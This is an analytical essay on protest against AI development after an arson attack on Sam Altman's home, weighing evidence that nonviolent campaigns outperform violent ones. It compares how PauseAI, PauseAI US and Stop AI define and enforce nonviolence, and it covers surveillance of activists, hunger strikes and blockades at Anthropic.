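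One reader doubted the whole literature, arguing that nobody wants to write a paper showing that violent protest works and no reviewer wants to approve one. Some such bias is likely, and it should lower confidence in the exact figures. But it hasn't prevented the publication of Fording, the Los Angeles study, the radical flank experiments or the meta-analysis's near-zero estimate for violence. The same reader argued that experiments miss the effect of fear, because a successful violent organisation can intimidate people into excusing it. That may be true of an armed movement that controls a neighbourhood, but people who fear extinction from AI have no such organisation, and isolated attackers whom the police quickly arrest can't intimidate a whole country.

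The success rate of nonviolent campaigns has also fallen. In 2020 Chenoweth published new figures for campaigns since 2010, which show a decline for both methods:

| | Campaigns from 1900 to 2006 | Campaigns since 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent | 53% succeeded | Under 34% succeeded |
| Violent | 26% succeeded | 8% succeeded |

Governments seem to have become better at surviving mass protest, so peaceful campaigns will probably fail more often than they succeed. This is a reason to be less optimistic about peaceful methods, but not a reason to prefer violence, whose success rate was lower to begin with and has fallen by a larger proportion. Nonviolent campaigns were about twice as likely to succeed as violent ones in the older figures and about four times as likely in the newer ones.

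### Opinion and press coverage after the attack

Americans already disliked AI before anyone attacked Altman's home. In a Quinnipiac University survey of about 1,400 adults in March 2026, 55 percent thought AI was doing more harm than good. In an NBC News poll the same month, a majority of registered voters thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, according to International Business Times UK's *Secret Docs Reveal Trump Admin Zeroes in on Data Centers*. The Wall Street Journal printed the Quinnipiac figure in July, so a reader could mistakenly think it reflects the attack.

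Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists*, reports that 52 percent of Americans were worried about AI after the attack. This can't be compared with the 55 percent who thought AI does more harm than good, because the two figures measure different opinions. To detect an effect of the attack, pollsters would need to have asked comparable people the same question shortly before and after 10 April. Even then, with 1,400 people in each poll, chance alone could produce a difference of almost four percentage points, so an effect as small as the one Wasow found for peaceful protest could easily go unnoticed.

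Roytburg (2026), in *Online response to the attack on Sam Altman's house*, found that older commentators mostly expressed regret and sympathy for Altman, while comments on Instagram and TikTok mostly cheered the attacker. She also found that pundits blamed Stop AI, Altman himself, and journalists who had criticised him. *AI*, The Week's digest of that month's coverage, grouped the attack with the Indianapolis shooting and attributed both to anger over jobs, water and electricity.

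This coverage fits neither side's predictions well. The attack got critics of AI into the news, and some columnists used it to argue that people had good reason to be angry. But such coverage did little for the campaign against extinction. A professor who spoke to Roytburg dismissed people worried about extinction as a fringe and said most of the anger came from ordinary consumers. Readers might have become more sympathetic to complaints about electricity bills without learning any more about superintelligence.

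### Legislation

Opponents of data centres were winning local victories before the attack. A research project called Data Center Watch counted $18 billion of projects blocked and $46 billion delayed over two years, according to Roytburg. By another count, 25 projects were cancelled after local opposition in 2025, four times as many as in 2024. Residents mostly objected to higher bills, water use, noise and lost green space.

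The Week reported in April that Maine was about to become the first state to ban data centres, and that voters in Festus, Missouri, had just removed local politicians who approved one. Missouri holds its municipal elections in early April, so the Festus vote almost certainly came before the attack. A bill close to passing in Maine that month must already have had most of its support. The credit for both belongs to residents who worked patiently and peacefully, not to Moreno-Gama's attack.

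By the autumn, the heads of some AI companies were calling for slower development. Five months had passed since the attack, and public worry about AI had many other causes, so the order of events is no evidence that the attack also led to these calls.

### Company security

Liferaft, a firm that scans the internet for threats on behalf of large companies, told The Wall Street Journal that digital threats against AI executives and data centres grew sevenfold between late February and May 2026, then fell somewhat in June. The attack may have inspired some of these threats, but the count starts more than a month before the attack, and without weekly figures nobody can tell how much of the increase came after it. Liferaft also sells protection against such threats, so it benefits if they seem numerous.

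Some of the threats had nothing to do with extinction. One man who threatened Anthropic wanted a refund, and another accused the company of stealing his work. Police records of threats to AI companies therefore can't be used to measure what the AI risk community inspires.

Companies were already increasing their spending on security well before 2026. The share of S&P 500 technology companies that disclosed spending on executive protection rose from 26.8 percent in 2021 to 38.1 percent in 2025. Palantir's spending rose by 150 percent in 2025, to nearly $3 million. Anthropic has had round-the-clock security staff since 2024. The attack probably added to the demand for guards, as security firms say.

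### Monitoring of activists

Several reports in 2026 seemed to confirm the prediction that violence would bring surveillance. The Intercept's *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI* (2026) published a police bulletin from a fusion centre in Philadelphia, an office where police forces and federal agencies share intelligence. Its analysts had searched social media for posts opposing data centres and concluded that violent extremists were probably interested in attacking data centres. They admitted having no specific information about plans to do so in the area. Their list of signs of increased danger included boycotts, disruptive protest and extensive criticism of electricity bills, all of which American law protects.

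But the analysts wrote the bulletin in December 2025, four months before the attack on Altman's home. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also dates it to late 2025. A police spokesman told The Intercept that the centre respects the right to protest and doesn't treat lawful speech as a crime in such assessments. Pennsylvania's governor apologised in 2010 after the state paid a private firm for reports on activists, including opponents of gas drilling. American police have evidently watched peaceful movements even when no attack prompted them to.

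Tom's Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of ‘anti-tech extremists’* summarises documents obtained by Wired in which the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and local agencies assess "anti-tech extremism". The FBI told reporters that it investigates people who commit or intend to commit violence and other federal crimes. Agencies have to respond to an attempt to burn down a house, but analysts who look for potential offenders by searching for angry posts about AI will mostly find citizens with a complaint, which is a danger for peaceful campaigners.

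In September 2026, the reporter Daniel Boguslaw accused Anthropic of building an extensive system to monitor activists. He cited a job advertisement for an analyst who would track threats including terrorism, crime and "activism", and an interview in which a security manager said he wanted the company's work to become "predictive". Anthropic denied that it was building a predictive system to watch activists, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic nella bufera*. The company said the work was ordinary physical security and that activism was one of many risks such teams follow.

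The evidence supports part of the accusation. Anthropic's staff follow protests, and in the interview they described using early notice of one to take an executive into a hotel by another entrance. The company also told The Wall Street Journal that it tracks "concerning behavior over time" and had been following several people before it reported them to police. This doesn't show that it keeps files on people merely for opposing AI. The interview dates from 2025, so the ambition to predict threats came before the attack. Anthropic's security team had been growing for years before the company published the job advertisement in August 2026.

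Boguslaw also reports efforts to have the government classify AI as critical infrastructure, like water and electricity. He fears that officials would then treat people who oppose AI companies as extremists. This resembles what opponents of violence warned about, though he doesn't attribute those efforts to the attack. The attack is more likely to affect the next dispute over surveillance. The Philadelphia analysts cited a meme and a blog post whose title alluded to a science fiction series, but anyone writing a similar bulletin now can cite a fire at Sam Altman's home.

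## What do pause groups promise about nonviolence, and how do they enforce it?

PauseAI, PauseAI US and Stop AI all promise nonviolence, but they differ on whom they ask to make the promise and whether it includes obeying the law. PauseAI publishes its rules in full. PauseAI US has described the agreement that its volunteers sign. Stop AI has set out its policy piecemeal, through a written proposal, public statements and its treatment of members who broke it.

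### The promises compared

Everyone who joins a PauseAI protest agrees to the group's Protesters Code of Conduct. They pledge to avoid physical and verbal aggression and not to provoke it in others, to treat police and bystanders with respect, and to obey the law. They also agree to follow police instructions unless these conflict with their own rights or safety, and to report threatening behaviour immediately. PauseAI defends the rule against violence on tactical grounds, calling violence "the quickest way to undermine our message". The group names no penalty for breaking the pledge.

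The penalties are in a second code, which covers all of PauseAI's events and online spaces. It bans threats, stalking, intimidation and sharing someone's private information. Possible responses range from an informal reminder to a permanent ban and referral to the authorities. Reports go to a safeguarding officer. Under PauseAI's safeguarding protocol, Discord moderators must pass concerns to this officer, who may tell the police if there is a risk of serious harm, even if the person who reported it objects.

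PauseAI seems to have written these rules mainly to protect its own participants. Most of the warning signs in the protocol are signs that someone is a victim, such as fear, isolation or harassment by another member. The protocol doesn't specifically list signs that a member may be planning to hurt an outsider, though "sudden changes in behaviour" might be one, and the provision on serious harm would allow a call to the police.

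PauseAI US requires its volunteers to sign an agreement to be nonviolent and follow the law. The group described the agreement after the lockdown at OpenAI, in a statement reproduced on the Effective Altruism Forum in *OpenAI Locks Down San Francisco Offices Following Alleged Threat From Activist* (Jacobine, 2025). Organisers also check protest signs and reject those with words or images that could even accidentally suggest violence, such as a picture of blood. They forbid figurative language that could be taken as a threat, and they assign a volunteer to keep the pavement clear. The group says its mission is to deliver "a moral message, never a threat". It doesn't say what happens to volunteers who break the agreement, but its founder had already expelled two people who wanted to break the law.

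Stop AI calls itself a "non-violent civil resistance organization". It has had an explicit policy of nonviolence from the start and counts damage to property as violence, but it doesn't promise to obey the law. In November 2025 it gave a moral reason for nonviolence, saying it wished no harm on anyone, including the people who develop superintelligence. Its members also had a tactical reason, and liked to cite research on the success of peaceful movements. In April 2026 its leaders said publicly that their commitment applied to "both actions and statements", Goldman reports.

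| | PauseAI protests | PauseAI US | Stop AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who promises | Everyone taking part | Volunteers, in writing | The organisation, on behalf of its members |
| What it rules out | Physical and verbal aggression | Violence, threats, and signs that suggest either | Violence, including damage to property |
| Breaking the law | Forbidden | Forbidden | Accepted if nonviolent |
| Main reason given | Violence would undermine the message | Nonviolence is a core value | It wishes no harm on anyone |
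| After a breach | No penalty in the pledge; up to a ban and a police report under the general code | Not stated | Expulsion and a police report in Kirchner's case |

After the attack on Sam Altman's home, PauseAI gave a moral reason for opposing violence. Its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that "everyone deserves to be safe, including Sam Altman and his loved ones". PauseAI has since written that it avoids personal attacks because they are unethical, not because they fail to serve its goals. But the pledge that protesters take contains only a general promise to treat people with dignity and a warning that violence would hurt the cause. Someone who believed violence would help the cause could simply disagree with that warning. PauseAI could fix this by copying a sentence from its later statement into the pledge.

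### Is damage to property violence?

The definition of violence matters most to Stop AI, because it accepts some law-breaking and so has to say where its limit is. PauseAI and PauseAI US forbid property damage anyway because it is a crime, so their members never have to decide whether it counts as violence.

People who prefer the narrow definition would reserve the word "violence" for attacks on people. They argue that English has no other word for this, and that hurting somebody is so much worse than breaking something that it needs its own name. The climate movement Extinction Rebellion takes roughly this view. Its guidance presents as peaceful an earlier campaign over Heathrow airport, in which members calmly cracked windows and stayed to take responsibility. The group judges such actions by how people behave during them and whether they take responsibility afterwards. Although it accepts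 some property damage, it tells members not to blame or shame individuals.

Those who prefer the broad definition consider what property damage can lead to. Besides the danger of fire, owners and guards may lawfully use reasonable force to protect property, so breaking a window can end with someone injured. Doing it calmly lowers that risk but is little comfort to an employee who hears the glass break and doesn't know what will happen next. Staff at AI companies have had reason to be nervous since November 2025.

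A group can avoid arguing about whether property destruction counts as violence by banning the two separately. Stop the Money Pipeline, a coalition that campaigns against the financing of fossil fuels, asks protesters to promise not to use physical violence against anyone and, as a separate item, not to destroy property. Its members know what they may not do even if they disagree about what "violence" means. Stop AI has a single rule, which works equally well only if everyone who joins knows that it also forbids property destruction, such as breaking windows.

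### Why Stop AI accepts arrest and PauseAI doesn't

The group explained its plan in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*. Members would block the company's doors, let the police arrest them, and use the trial to plead necessity, a defence for people who break the law in an emergency to prevent a greater harm. If they won, they hoped to be legally free to keep blocking the entrances. They acknowledged that climate activists had used this defence with mixed results.

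People who practice civil disobedience have long accepted arrest. The philosopher John Rawls thought that people who break a law openly and accept the punishment show respect for the legal system as a whole, unlike those who break it secretly. Openness also lets the police and the targeted company prepare. Before its protest at OpenAI in February 2025, Stop AI announced that at least six people would risk arrest by sitting down in front of the doors, according to KTVU's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*.

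Prosecutors said the activists at that protest chained and padlocked the front door, sat down in front of it and refused to move to the public pavement nearby. Wynd Kaufmyn, a 69-year-old retired teacher, used the necessity defence, arguing that she had acted to prevent a catastrophe, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, testified for her. In June 2026 a jury convicted her of trespass, interfering with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* reports that she went to jail for seven days in August, and supporters believe she is the first person jailed for protesting against AI. According to NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail*, the district attorney said the verdict confirmed that protesters can't put public safety at risk to advance their cause, while one AI safety researcher suggested that history might remember Kaufmyn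 as the "Rosa Parks of AI risk".

An acquittal would have gained Stop AI less than it hoped, because one jury's verdict doesn't bind the next. The necessity defence is also awkward for people who want to rule out violence, since a protester who pleads it has to say that the danger is imminent and that lawful methods can't prevent it, and an attacker would say the same. Stop AI therefore needs a separate reason to go no further than blocking doors. The group gave one in its November 2025 statement, the belief that hurting people is wrong, which is not part of a necessity plea.

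PauseAI requires its volunteers to obey the law. This is simpler to follow than a rule against violence, because volunteers can usually find out whether an action is legal but may disagree for a long time about whether it is violent. PauseAI also wants citizens, politicians and the AI industry to negotiate a pause, and it believes that lawful, peaceful work is already persuading decision makers. PauseAI US plans its protests with the authorities and with any security staff at the site, which would be difficult if it also chained the doors shut. It objected in particular to obstructing people who want to leave a building. The disadvantage of the rule is that governments decide what is legal. If one of the many countries where PauseAI has chapters banned all protest, the pledge as written would forbid members there to protest.

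PauseAI's leaders kept their own promise by refusing to allow illegal action, but the law-breaking went ahead under another group's name. PauseAI US had worked with Kirchner on a lawful protest at OpenAI in February 2024, when he was organising as "No AGI". After the split, he and Reichstadter belonged to a group that did not prohibit illegal action.

### Expelling a founder

In November 2025 Stop AI had to enforce its promise against Kirchner himself. It expelled him, went to the police, took steps to notify security staff at the big American companies developing superintelligence, and published a warning for anyone else who might be at risk. This meant publicly naming a friend as a possible danger and giving the group's critics evidence to use against it. A small group of volunteers probably couldn't have done much more that week.

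Stop AI ended the warning by telling Kirchner that the group cared about him and that, as far as it knew, he hadn't yet "crossed a line you can't come back from". It then added, "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." In the comment with the most votes under Jacobine's post, a reader called those last two sentences really inappropriate on a day when hundreds of people were afraid he might hurt them, and thought Kirchner must never work on AI in any capacity again. Another commenter guessed that the group meant only that he hadn't harmed anyone in real life, though by the group's own account he had just assaulted a colleague.

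Unlike the slogan, the sentence about the line was probably meant to tell Kirchner that he could still come back. Hearing that might make a frightened man who has disappeared less dangerous, even if it sounds too gentle to the people he may have threatened.

Remmelt Ellen, an adviser to Stop AI, wrote that he had asked the organisers to change the statement but that they hadn't. He described the episode as a mental health crisis. According to him, Kirchner had panicked often in the preceding months, and some organisers had spoken to him sternly. Ellen said people then agreed that Kirchner should give up his leading role. Ellen partly blamed Yudkowsky's picture of a sudden AI takeover, and he told people to stop saying that AGI might kill everyone by 2027. Tobias Häberli, another forum member, found this response discouraging because he wanted Stop AI to think hard about its own part in what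 had happened.

If Ellen's account is right, the group noticed trouble long before the assault, but the nonviolence policy would have been little use then because Kirchner had not broken it. Expelling him after the assault would have carried its own risk. In its statement after the attack on Altman's home, PauseAI says that the dangerous alternative to peaceful movements is desperate individuals acting alone, "without anyone urging restraint", and a newly expelled member may become one of them. Ellen says the organisers checked on Kirchner every day after the assault. Taking away his position and his access to money while staying in touch was probably the best they could do, but he still disappeared.

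### A stranger on two forums

PauseAI says Moreno-Gama attended none of its events, so he would never have taken its protest pledge. He visited two public forums. On Stop AI's forum, he asked whether talk of violence would get him banned, received a firm "yes", and stopped posting. The rule worked in that nobody on the forum had to read an argument for violence, but it also ended the group's contact with him. A moderator might have learned something useful by asking why he wanted to know, or might have learned nothing.

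On PauseAI's server, moderators warned him over a message they had flagged as ambiguous. Goldman quotes his post of 3 December 2025, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act," but doesn't say whether it led to the warning. When he posted it, it could just as well have been an appeal to write to Congress, though it sounds sinister now. PauseAI's chief executive later told supporters to drop everything and act.

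Stricter moderators would flag more of the dangerous people, but also many more harmless ones. Suppose a forum has 10,000 members, one of whom will attack somebody. The moderators have a 90 percent chance of flagging that person, and they wrongly flag 1 percent of everyone else. They will flag about 100 harmless members, and each flagged member has a less than 1 percent chance of being the attacker. A warning is a reasonable response to those odds. If the moderators reported every flagged member to the police, they would be treating harmless supporters as suspects, which is what campaigners fear the authorities will do.

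PauseAI banned Moreno-Gama after news of the attack. A moderator began deleting his messages, as is normal for a banned user, but stopped when the group realised that investigators might want them. PauseAI disclosed this itself. It could easily prevent this from happening again by saving a copy of a banned user's messages before deleting them.

Pledges have more effect on people who want a role in the group. Elmore told Goldman that Moreno-Gama "didn't get any further in onboarding", and anyone who did would have had to sign the agreement and work alongside organisers who might notice something wrong. But a person planning an attack doesn't need a role, and could lie when signing. If PauseAI closed its server to strangers, it would lose contact with the frightened newcomers it hopes to draw into peaceful work, and they would go on talking somewhere else.

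The duty to report is probably the most useful part of PauseAI's pledge, because it can protect people outside the group from someone who no longer cares what the group thinks. Warnings and bans only affect someone who wants to stay in the group. Many protest movements would refuse to include such a duty. Stop the Money Pipeline, for example, has its protesters promise not to talk to the police during an action. PauseAI asks its protesters to go to the police when they see threatening behaviour, and Stop AI called the police about its own founder even though they had repeatedly arrested its members.

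### Hunger strikes

A hunger strike breaks none of these pledges, but it pressures a company by endangering the striker, and some people worried about AI dislike it for that reason. Outside Google DeepMind in September 2025, Trazzi fainted and ended his fast on the advice of two doctors, while another protester, Denys Sheremet, carried on. The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers on two continents call for an end to AI* (2025) describes Reichstadter, who had fasted for two weeks over climate change in 2022, coaching Sheremet about nutrition on a video call from San Francisco. According to Morgan's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), neither Anthropic nor DeepMind responded to the strikes.

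Supporters of AI safety argued about whether the strikes were worth it. One participant in *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, reasoned that a hunger strike can either attract the public's attention or force the target to give in. The participant thought that Anthropic clearly wouldn't give in and that the public wasn't ready to care about AI safety, so the strike would mostly impress people who already agreed. This prediction was right about Anthropic but too pessimistic about attention, since several national publications covered the protest. In a LessWrong discussion with the same title, a supporter argued that it made sense to strike outside Anthropic, the company with the better reputation for safety, because OpenAI would have removed the protesters sooner and many Anthropic employees cared about the danger and might start to argue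 about it among themselves.

In late November 2026, 22-year-old Elliot Callender began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. He objects to recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems develop better AI systems. Pho's *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (2026) reports that he had reached his tenth day by 2 December. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) lists eight conditions, any one of which would end the strike. Some would need a government, such as a treaty that halts AI development. But Anthropic could meet one itself by putting the warning "AI might kill everyone" on its products, with some explanation. It had already given investors a similar warning in the prospectus for its share sale. Reichstadter's demand that the company stop developing its most advanced AI was never likely to be met.

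Callender will end his hunger strike if his health falls below limits he has set, or if he decides that his time would be better spent on something else. He openly uses his hunger as leverage, saying that it would be "bad press for Anthropic" if he had to go more than 40 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*. Anthropic can refuse, and nobody there is in danger, so this isn't violence even under the broadest definition above. The risk is to Callender and to anyone who copies him. A second protester, Sky Parker, soon joined him for a planned four-day fast.

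### Blockades in November 2026

Two protests took place outside Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November 2026, the day its shares began trading. At the first, former researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI joined local people in calling for more regulation and an end to recursive self-improvement. Stop AI began the second at noon, and its members sat down in front of the doors. Police arrested and cited four of them at the request of the building's owner, according to KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*. *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026) reports that more than 100 people had demonstrated, but most had gone home by the time of the arrests.

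One of the four was Reichstadter. Stop AI had said in April that it removed him in 2025 over provocative statements about violence, yet he was at its blockade with a megaphone, introducing himself as a co-founder. Neither KTVU nor Pho says whether the group had taken him back. If it hadn't, his presence shows that expulsion does little to stop someone from speaking at a protest on a public street. If it had, the group owes the public an explanation of what changed, because its claim to control its members' language rested partly on his removal.

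Reichstadter told the crowd that the sit-in was the first step towards mass collective action. People in the movement who oppose blockades fear that such protests will turn the companies' engineers against safety work and divide the public. One worry in the forum discussion that Alistair started was that people would wrongly picture the danger as killer robots.

In *The pro-Anthropic protest*, Tadepalli (2026) praises the lawful rally's turnout and energy but complains that the protesters were far too friendly to the company. Some of their signs were in-jokes that only AI researchers would understand, and one reproached Anthropic for breaking its word, as though it were an ally. A speaker cried "shut it down!" to cheers, then hurried back to the microphone to explain that this meant only recursive self-improvement. Tadepalli thinks a reporter would have seen a dispute among friends and missed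 the urgency. Protesters could address this criticism without breaking the law. PauseAI's pledge asks them to respect everyone they meet, and they can do so while saying plainly that a company should stop.

In December Pho described a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates say the danger is and how open they are to drastic measures. Part of that gap is deliberate, since all three groups rule out violence however urgent the danger becomes. Campaigners can still choose to blockade, and the penalties so far have been light. Kaufmyn got a week in jail, and each of the four people at Anthropic got a ticket with a court date. The main obstacle for many campaigners is therefore likely to be doubt that blockades do any good.
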